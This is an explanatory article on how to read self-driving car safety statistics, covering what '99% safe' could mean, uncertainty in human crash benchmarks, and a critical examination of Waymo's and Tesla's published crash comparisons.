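# Self-driving car safety statistics and failures that come without warning

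## What does "safe 99% of the time" mean for a car?

A self-driving car uses a computer for some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Depending on the car, the user may have to watch the road constantly or may be free to sit in the back and read. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these cars into numbered levels according to what the human still has to do.

A supervised system (SAE Level 2) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an example. With conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself in set conditions and the human may look away, but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. A driverless car (Level 4) needs no human driver within its operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, speeds and times its makers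 designed it for. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that nobody in a Level 4 car has to monitor the driving or respond urgently. They work for Waymo, whose robotaxis are Level 4.

A failure is any time the system, while driving, does something wrong or doesn't do something it should, such as missing a stopped lorry, drifting over a lane line or braking hard for a shadow. A failure signal is any warning the user gets before harm occurs, whether a chime and a message or just an odd wobble in the steering. A silent failure is one without a failure signal. An override is when the human takes control from the system by pressing the brake or turning the wheel.

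The danger of a silent failure depends on who is watching the road. The driver of a supervised system may still catch the failure, because they are supposed to be watching. Under conditional automation, the driver is allowed to look away, so if the car issues no takeover request, quite possibly nobody notices. A passenger in a driverless car isn't expected to take over, so safety depends on the car's own backups, such as bringing itself to a safe stop.

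Companies, regulators and owners mostly use averages to describe how safe these cars are. Even when the average is excellent, the person in the car can have no idea when the next failure will happen. But the first and simpler problem is working out what is being averaged.

### 99% of what?

Suppose someone calls a car safe 99% of the time, and means that 99 trips in 100 pass without a failure. A person who makes two trips a day makes 730 a year, and 1% of 730 is about 7 failures. The chance of getting through 100 trips without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of a whole clean year is about 1 in 1,500. (This treats every trip as an independent draw with the same risk. Real failures bunch together in certain conditions, so some drivers would see far more than 7 and others fewer.)

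Now suppose the 99% refers to miles. The car fails once every 100 miles on average, and only about 90% of ten-mile trips are free of failures. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, puts US driving in 2024 at 3,294 billion miles and the number of licensed drivers at 241 million, or roughly 13,700 miles per driver. The average driver would then have about 137 failures a year, or two to three a week.

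The failure rate is even higher if the 99% refers to minutes. At 30 miles an hour a mile takes two minutes, so a car that gets through 99% of its minutes without a failure fails about twice as often as one that gets through 99% of its miles. Roughly one half-hour drive in four would contain a failure. The phrase could also mean, literally, that the car drives badly for 1% of the time, which is 36 seconds in every hour. The danger would then depend heavily on whether those seconds come as one stretch in the wrong lane or as dozens of brief wobbles that correct themselves.

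Results from test scenarios are the hardest to translate into failure rates on the road. A developer might put a car through 100 staged situations (a child stepping out, a lorry stopped in the lane) and report that it handled 99. The same score could mean a failure every ten miles or one every million miles, depending on how often drivers meet the situation the car failed.

### How often people crash

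Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Human drivers have many nines of reliability per mile.

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has the latest full-year US counts. It estimates that there were 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in 2024, including 1,676,700 that injured someone but killed no one. Its figure of 36,297 fatal crashes is a complete count. Dividing the miles driven by these counts gives one police-reported crash every 533,000 miles, one injury crash every 1.96 million and one fatal crash every 91 million.

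Dividing crashes by miles understates the chance that a given vehicle is in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues say that confusing crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile invalidates a comparison, and they found this error in several earlier studies of automated cars. The National Safety Council estimates that about 10.9 million vehicles were in the crashes that NHTSA counted. The table uses both the crash counts and the vehicle counts.

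| Severity (US, 2024) | Miles driven per crash | Miles driven per vehicle in a crash | Share of miles without a crash, per vehicle | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 533,000 | 301,000 | 99.9997% | 5 |
| Injury crash | 1.96 million | 1.07 million | 99.99991% | 6 |
| Fatal crash | 91 million | 59 million | 99.999998% | 7 |

The ordinary driver completes 99.9997% of miles without a police-reported crash. If "99% safe" meant that a car crashed on 1% of its miles, it would crash about 3,000 times as often as the average human-driven vehicle, and no one would sell it or ride in it. Anyone who uses the phrase approvingly must mean something milder than a crash.

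### Most failures harm nobody

A failure causes a crash only if something is in the way and nobody corrects the error in time. A car that drifts over a lane line on an empty road has failed, but it only frightens the people inside.

*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports that safety drivers in California, who were trained to anticipate trouble, made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3,669,472 miles of test driving between September 2014 and November 2018. That is one every 23 miles, whereas 99% reliability per mile would mean one every 100. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, records 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles of automated driving by Google's test fleet from 2009 to 2015. Two involved injury and none a death. The two sets of figures cover different fleets and years, and neither is a guide to any car on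 sale now, but they put the ratio of takeovers to crashes somewhere in the thousands.

The ratio may be high because most of those failures would have come to nothing anyway, or because trained professionals stopped many that would have ended in a crash. These explanations have very different implications for an ordinary owner. Developers try to separate the cases by simulating what the car would have done if the human had not intervened, but Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations add uncertainty of their own. Goodall thinks crash rates from testing probably would not carry over to members of the public, who may be tired, distracted and new to the technology.

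We can use the table to make a rough estimate for a supervised system that fails every 100 miles. The average vehicle is in a police-reported crash every 301,000 miles, so for the car and its driver together to do no worse, no more than about one in 3,000 failures can end in such a crash, and no more than roughly one in 590,000 can end in a fatal one. The true limits are lower, because other people's mistakes also cause some crashes. Luck and empty roads will keep some failures from causing a crash, but the driver must override the rest. A driverless car has no driver to fall back on, so it needs a much lower rate of dangerous failures.

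### Proving that a rare event is rare

A long record without a crash is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a crash in any one mile is *p*, the chance of *n* crash-free miles in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that leaves a 5% chance of a crash-free record. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so after *n* miles without a crash, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

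One owner's crash-free year is weak evidence that a car is safe. Someone who has driven 13,700 miles in a year without a crash can be 95% confident only that the car crashes less than once every 4,600 miles or so. The average vehicle goes about 66 times as far between crashes. Even if a car crashed every 50,000 miles on average, six times as often as the average vehicle, about three-quarters of its owners would finish their first year without a crash.

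For deaths the numbers grow very large. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles a fleet would have to cover, without a single death, to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula is the exact version of the rule of three:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the reliability per mile. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, which makes *R* 99.9999989%. With *C* at 95%, *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. With 10,000 cars it would take six weeks, as Kalra pointed out in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Google had 55 test vehicles at the time, so companies could not yet prove this much before launch with the fleets they had, but larger fleets could make it possible.

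The 275 million miles is a minimum, though people often quote it as if it were always enough. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, so it would usually fail the test despite being safe enough to pass. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculate how much driving more demanding tests would take. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes 11 billion miles. The same improvement would take only 161 million miles to show for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths. Evidence about minor crashes is therefore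 available years before evidence about deaths. Developers also keep changing the software, so part of any long record describes versions no longer in use.

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles the cars have driven. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the distance driven, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. If a company doesn't, its crash rate can't be calculated from the crash reports alone.

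### The human benchmark is uncertain too

Nobody knows how often human drivers crash, so the baseline for judging self-driving cars is uncertain. Many crashes never reach the police. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, while NHTSA's figure is 6.18 million. By the Council's estimate, a vehicle is in some kind of crash about every 141,000 miles, compared with every 301,000 miles by NHTSA's.

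Older estimates differ on how many crashes the records miss. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that the records miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Goodall cites NHTSA work in which drivers failed to report 15% of injury crashes to the police, and another 9% were reported but never entered in a database. For damage-only crashes, both figures were 24%. The NHTSA work relied on telephone surveys that asked people to recall a year's worth of crashes, and minor ones are easy to forget.

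Instruments record crashes more reliably than drivers remember them. One large American study recorded more than 3,500 drivers over three years and about 30 million miles, and found 20.2 crashes per million miles, or one every 49,500 miles. The total includes low-speed bumps that did no damage, so it doesn't measure danger. The rate is about six times the police-reported one for the same kind of driving, which shows how much the result depends on the definition of a crash. Differing definitions tend to make automated cars look worse because, as Scanlon and colleagues note, their crash reports have no minimum for property damage, while reports for human drivers mostly do.

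Another difficulty is that the average includes drunk drivers. NHTSA attributes 30% of road deaths in 2024 to crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. A car that matches the average is, in Goodall's words, "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used the recorded driving to estimate the crash rate of a model driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Such driving made up about 18.7% of the sampled driving but 12.3% of the crashes, which implies a rate of 1,347 crashes per 100 million miles, a third below the average of 2,020.

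Removing only drunk driving barely changed Goodall's figure, which fell from 2,020 to 2,010, while removing inattentive driving lowered it to 1,350. This is probably because the data consist largely of minor bumps, many of which result from distraction. Drunk driving accounts for a much larger share of deaths. NHTSA's overall rate for 2024 was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, and subtracting the 0.36 attributed to alcohol-impaired driving leaves 0.83. This slightly understates the death rate for sober drivers, because the denominator still includes miles that people drove drunk, but it suggests that a car with an average death rate would have a death rate about 40% higher than a sober human's. Being "as safe as the average driver" may therefore not be a good enough standard for someone who never drinks and drives.

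The benchmark also varies by location. For the first three months of 2026, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. Scanlon and colleagues found that ignoring region, road type or vehicle type can bias a comparison. They also found that earlier studies had not adjusted for weather, traffic density or time of day, mostly because nobody had mileage figures broken down that way.

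The national death rate also changes over time. It was 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to a projected 1.10 in 2025. A car that matched the human drivers of 2021 and stayed the same would be about 25% deadlier per mile than the human drivers of 2025.

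## What do the published crash figures show, and what do they leave out?

Waymo and Tesla both publish figures in which their cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Waymo's figures cover driverless cars, while Tesla's mostly cover a system that a human supervises, so they measure the car and the human together.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo keeps a running comparison on its website. The latest update covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

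Waymo starts with the crash reports it has to file with NHTSA, which requires one whenever an automated vehicle is in a crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. It counts these crashes regardless of fault. It leaves out cases where nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was parked, because police records of human crashes don't count such vehicles either. It grades each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

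Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own cars have driven few miles so far. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which avoids an error that Scanlon and colleagues found in earlier studies.

Waymo then makes two adjustments to the human figures. Using an NHTSA estimate, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the police count of injury crashes by almost half. It does not adjust the counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes in this way. Because crash rates are higher in dense districts, Waymo also weights the human rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. A robotaxi that operates in central San Francisco is therefore compared with people driving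 there rather than across the whole city.

### What the comparison shows

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It also gives the differences as numbers of crashes (841 and 55 fewer), so we can work out the approximate counts.

| Severity | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
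|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The table's intervals come from treating the human figure as exact and Waymo's count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare events. For serious injuries, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing those limits by the human figure of 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain any of the three reductions.

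The intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark, which could matter more than the uncertainty they do cover. The most obvious possible source of error is the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo still has 74% fewer than that.

The result also varies a lot by city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, 71% fewer in Phoenix and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of this variation comes from differences in the human crash rate, which runs from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate runs from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five areas. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers, and leaving it out lowers the overall reduction to about 73%. For someone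 in Los Angeles, the 65% figure is probably more relevant than the overall one.

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions (88 against an expected 169), which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. Even a perfect driver would sometimes be rear-ended, although braking unexpectedly can make this more likely.

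### Objections to Waymo's figures

The most common objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. Its employees chose the benchmark and wrote the papers describing the method. Waymo replies that the method has passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It also points out that its crash counts come from public federal records, and it offers the data for download so others can repeat the calculation.

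These are good answers about the method, but Waymo has driven about four-fifths of its miles since that study ended, and no journal has reviewed the update to June 2026 itself. Waymo is also the only source for the mileage. It classifies serious-injury crashes from police reports that it has to request, and it marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. The category has only three crashes, so if late reports added three more, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

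Insurance claims provide a partial check. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part in this study too, but insurance claims and police reports are filed separately, so the same reporting gaps are unlikely to explain both results. When the study compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, which suggests that newer vehicles account for little of the difference.

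Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo says that nobody has local mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, and that it is comparing its cars with driving as it is now. Goodall's model careful driver crashed about a third less often than average, and lowering the benchmark crash rate by that much still leaves Waymo with about 73% fewer injury crashes. The adjustment could be larger for injury crashes than for the minor crashes in his data. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day because it lacks hourly mileage data for human drivers, and the cities where it operates get almost no snow.

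Deaths are a much bigger gap. Waymo doesn't report them separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, which is reasonable. At the national rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash every 59 million miles, human drivers would have had between four and five such crashes over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo had been in only one, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 6% chance of doing that well by luck. Waymo's mileage has nearly reached the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

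Waymo cites a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, instead of a death rate. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like this help with design, but they cover crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

Some critics argue that Waymo's cars look safer because they are sometimes empty, such as on the way to a pickup, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. Waymo replies that its counts include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag figures support this reply. The reduction is 82% for both injuries and airbag deployments, and in single-vehicle crashes, where empty seats should matter most, Waymo had no airbag deployments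 when 54 were expected.

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, writes that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He is right to distinguish trips from miles, since a robotaxi also drives empty miles to reach its passenger. But on Waymo's figures for injury crashes, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five times as far per trip as a human-driven car to lose its advantage. His doubt is more justified for deaths, and for roads and weather conditions where Waymo has hardly driven.

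The record also combines data from every version of Waymo's software. This matters less than it once did because the fleet is growing so fast. Waymo's update to March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles, and nearly a fifth of the total came from the next three months. The crash reductions barely changed between the two updates.

### Tesla's 7 times, or 8, or 2.4

Tesla's figures for FSD count "major collisions", mostly crashes that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint. In February 2026 the company published North American figures for the latest 12 months. Teslarati reproduces the distances, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts. "Active safety" in the table means features such as automatic emergency braking that assist a human driver.

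| Driving | Major collisions | Miles per major collision | Advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 5.30 million | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety | over 16,000 | 2.18 million | 2.4 times |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety | 250 | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | nearly 5 million | 660,000 | 8.0 times |

*Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that Tesla's headline claim was "7X" fewer major collisions. By Tesla's own numbers, the figure is now 8 times fewer than the US average. A Tesla owner deciding whether to turn on FSD already has a car with active safety, so the relevant comparison is with Teslas that have active safety but aren't using FSD. Against those cars, the advantage is 2.4 times.

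Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point about an earlier set of figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025). Tesla claimed that its cars went 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. Manually driven Teslas with active safety went about 5 million miles, so the distance with FSD on was 1.8 times as long.

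### The driver's rescues count as the car's successes

Suppose FSD steers towards a stopped lorry and the driver brakes in time. Tesla records no collision, and the miles count in FSD's favour.

If drivers prevent a share *s* of the major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, the car on its own would travel 5.3 million × (1 − *s*) miles between them. That would be 530,000 miles if drivers prevent 90% of these collisions, and 53,000 miles if they prevent 99%. Both cases produce the same published figure, so the collision rate can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

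Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence the company prepared for European regulators, credits the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the system that monitors their attention. It argues that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". This is fair for a supervised system, because people use the car and its driver in combination. But the 5.3-million-mile figure can't justify watching the road less, because Tesla measured it with drivers supervising.

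This problem affects Waymo's figures less because no one sits behind the wheel ready to brake, though the cars can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations.

### Different roads, cars and drivers

Drivers choose when to use a supervised system, and they tend to choose easy roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's older reports on Autopilot, the company's simpler supervised system. According to Tesla's figures, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with only active safety features. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. After Goodall adjusted for road type, the difference shrank to 10%.

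Goodall also estimated that adjusting for driver age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. A fleet with few very young drivers will look safer than the general public regardless of its software. His method can be applied to FSD, but his results can't because they describe an older product.

Tesla now publishes enough data to repeat the road-type adjustment for FSD. The figures below cover January to October 2025 in North America. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local roads are mostly residential.

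| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, manual with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

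FSD does more of its driving on highways than manual drivers do, so the 61% in the bottom row overstates its advantage. If we apply FSD's rate on each type of road to the mix of roads that manual drivers use, its overall rate rises from 0.200 to 0.262, and its advantage falls from 61% to 48%, or from 2.5 times to 1.9 times. Road type therefore explains far less of FSD's advantage than it did of Autopilot's.

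The remaining difference isn't necessarily due to the software. Tesla says it can't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause. Conditions can vary widely even on the same kind of highway, and a driver who meets fog or roadworks may turn FSD off. Koopman also mentions reports of FSD switching itself off in sun glare. When that happens, the human drives the dangerous stretch and those miles count as manual driving.

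The cars being compared also differ in age. The "US average" car is more than 12 years old, and the Teslas without active safety are mostly early models from before 2014. Comparing FSD with either group mixes the effect of FSD with a decade of progress in car safety. The comparison with other modern Teslas is also inexact, because in the road-by-road data Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with its latest computer, Hardware 4, and lists no such limit for the manual group.

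The drivers may differ too. Koopman divides 6.4 billion FSD miles by roughly 2.9 million equipped US vehicles and gets only about 2,200 miles per vehicle, which suggests that a minority of owners do most of the FSD driving. These owners might be older, richer or more careful than others, or live where the roads are better. Tesla's tables have no breakdown by driver age, so outsiders can't repeat the age part of Goodall's adjustment.

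Koopman concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's report was too flawed to support any useful conclusion. The road-by-road tables have since answered one of his main objections by making it harder to attribute FSD's whole advantage to highway driving. But comparing the same drivers in the same conditions, with FSD on and off, could still give a quite different number.

### What counts as a collision

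Tesla's comparison with the US average also uses two different definitions of a crash. Tesla counts its own collisions by airbag and restraint deployments, but takes the national figure from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing after crashes that set off no airbag, so the national figure includes milder crashes than Tesla's.

*Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech*, a Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy published on 28 May 2026, examined Tesla's safety statistics. Telegraph India carries the same text as *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, and ten called the result misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation of safety. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full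 Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that the investigation found Tesla's statistics were inflated about threefold. Dividing the 8-times advantage by three gives about 2.7, close to the 2.4 from the comparison within Tesla's own fleet.

On 16 June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. Two of the four objections in their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) concern the mismatched crash definitions and the comparison of new Teslas with old cars. The letter draws mostly on Reuters and Koopman, so it adds more political pressure than independent evidence.

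The senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts that as manual driving. Koopman quotes Tesla's explanation that five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, but replies that people can take much longer when something unexpected happens.

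Nobody outside Tesla can say how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after FSD disengages. At the crash rate for manual driving, FSD would have had about 2,020 major collisions over its 4.4 billion miles rather than 830. The five-second window would have to leave out nearly 1,200 major collisions to erase FSD's advantage completely, though leaving out far fewer could reduce it.

The fourth objection is that Tesla's data, which it collects automatically over the mobile network, may omit crashes violent enough to destroy the car's communication equipment. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Some severe crashes of manually driven Teslas are probably missing for the same reason, so the problem weakens the comparison with the US average more than the comparison between Teslas. It also makes the collision count a poor guide to deaths,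 which Tesla doesn't report separately in its safety figures.

Tesla defends its method on its website. It calls the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas the most direct one because all the data come from the same fleet and recording system. It says it chose the federal towing sample because the broader federal sample consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, while the fatality records cover only the most severe crashes. It admits that its assumptions could raise or lower the US average, and adds that many human crashes are never reported to the police. Tesla argues that the fleet data already show the result and that the US average only reinforces it.

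The first part of this defence is sound, and it supports advertising the figure of 2.4 times. The second part doesn't explain why Tesla avoided the federal data on airbag deployments, which the senators say were available. The separate US averages for highways and other roads are even weaker. Because the federal sources have no matching breakdown, Tesla splits the national figure using the pattern in its own manually driven cars, so the averages partly reflect Tesla drivers.

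The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's figures, and why it allows Tesla to redact crash details.

### What Tesla's video reviewers saw

Reuters also interviewed nine former "data labelers", workers who annotate video from customers' cars to train FSD. They described cars that failed to stop for school buses or avoid emergency vehicles, and near misses with children playing in the street. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, according to the Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Four former employees said that before public demonstrations, staff mapped routes and trained the software on particular hazards, work that Tesla couldn't repeat everywhere. Tesla didn't answer Reuters's detailed questions.

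This testimony is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes FSD makes, but poor evidence of how often it makes them. Tesla's customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD in early 2026. If the system did something alarming only once every million miles, the reviewers could still receive about 20 frightening clips a day. Those failures would be real, but an owner could also truthfully report years of driving without seeing one. The claim about demonstrations is more directly useful because it suggests that a flawless public ride is weak evidence of how FSD performs on an ordinary street.

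### Tesla's European evidence

Tesla's evidence page for Europe includes a test that comes close to measuring "99% safe" literally. Between June and November 2025, Tesla-trained drivers repeatedly took FSD along fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla scored each encounter with a road feature, such as a traffic light or a roundabout, separately. FSD passed if it got through without the driver taking over, and failed if the driver thought they had to intervene for safety or to avoid breaking a traffic law.

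Tesla summarises the result as over 230,000 tests with a pass rate of "99%+". The figures in its table add up to 233,021 tests and 2,267 failures, a pass rate of 99.03%.

Multiplying each route's length by its number of runs gives about 14,200 miles. That means roughly one failed test every six miles, or between three and four per run, with a typical run lasting a little over an hour. There may have been fewer separate interventions, because one takeover at a junction could count against both the traffic light and the crosswalk. Tesla chose routes full of difficult situations, so an ordinary trip should have fewer failures. Still, a driver who heard "99%" would probably not expect to intervene several times an hour.

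Tesla discloses where the failures happened, including 846 at traffic lights and 572 at intersections. The pass rate was lowest for keeping out of bus lanes and for stop signs, at about 93% each. The tables also break down results by weather and time of day. They don't show what the car did wrong in each case, or what would have happened if the driver had waited. A failure at a traffic light could mean the car hesitated at a green light or was about to run a red one.

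Tesla classifies none of the 2,267 failures as safety-critical, although its definition of a failure includes interventions needed "to maintain safe operations". A trained driver who intervenes early prevents the event that would have shown how serious the mistake was. The absence of safety-critical events therefore reflects the combined performance of FSD and a professional driver, much like the collision rates.

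The same page reports about one million miles of European test driving with no collision due to FSD's performance. That distance is too short to show much, because manually driven Teslas with active safety have a major collision only about every 3.5 million miles in Europe. A fleet no safer than those cars would most likely also have driven a million miles without a major collision.

Data from European customers are more informative. Tesla's figures for 10 April to 26 July 2026, reported by EVwire (2026), cover the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. Cars on FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had between eight and nine. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, but drivers chose when to use FSD, so the driving conditions may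 have differed. On other roads, FSD had six collisions. EVwire reports that a later edition extends the period to 24 August and draws on about 70,000 users.

FSD's safety advantage depends on which human drivers it is compared with. On highways in 2025, North American drivers using FSD had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, a 45% advantage over American manual driving. European drivers in manually driven Teslas with active safety had 0.117, about the same as FSD's rate. Roads and drivers differ between the two regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FSD.

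### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with human safety monitors in some cars and other monitors working remotely. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Five of them happened in December and January. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crash about four times as often.

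That comparison is unfair to Tesla, much as Tesla's comparison with towed cars is unfair to human drivers. Companies have to report even very light contact involving an automated vehicle. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile an hour. When low-speed bumps are counted too, ordinary drivers crash about every 49,500 miles, slightly more often than Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the 14 were serious.

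With only fourteen crashes, the estimated crash rate also has a wide margin of error. The 95% interval runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, and the true uncertainty is larger because the mileage is itself an estimate. The record is consistent with a service that is clearly worse than human drivers or one that is roughly as good. It doesn't support the claim Tesla's finance chief made after the launch, that a car on FSD is ten times safer than a human-driven one. Some of the cars also carried monitors who could intervene, so the record doesn't show how the cars would perform without them.

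## When is a good average not enough to decide whether to rely on the car?

The crash rates that Waymo and Tesla publish are averages over all sorts of roads, hours and weather. Even an accurate average can be little help in deciding whether to rely on the car for the next ten minutes, because the risk during that time may be many times higher or lower than the average.

### What goes into an average

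Suppose we sort all driving into conditions, such as clear daylight, heavy rain and low sun. Let *w* be the share of driving that happens in a condition and *f* the failure rate in it. The overall failure rate *F* is then:

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Suppose a car's supervised system fails on 0.1% of trips in clear conditions and 18.1% of trips in sun glare. If 95% of trips are clear and 5% have glare, *F* is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18.1% = 1%. The car completes 99% of its trips without a failure, but about 90% of its failures happen in glare.

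A driver who knows that the system fails mostly when the sun is low can switch it off then. Over 1,000 trips, they would drive 50 themselves, and the system would fail about once on the other 950, instead of ten times on all 1,000. A driver who knows only that the system works on 99% of trips could also drive 50 themselves, but they would have to pick those trips at random. They would avoid half a failure on average, compared with nine for the first driver.

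Glare dazzles people too. Switching the system off in glare helps only if the driver alone would do better than the system does with the driver watching it.

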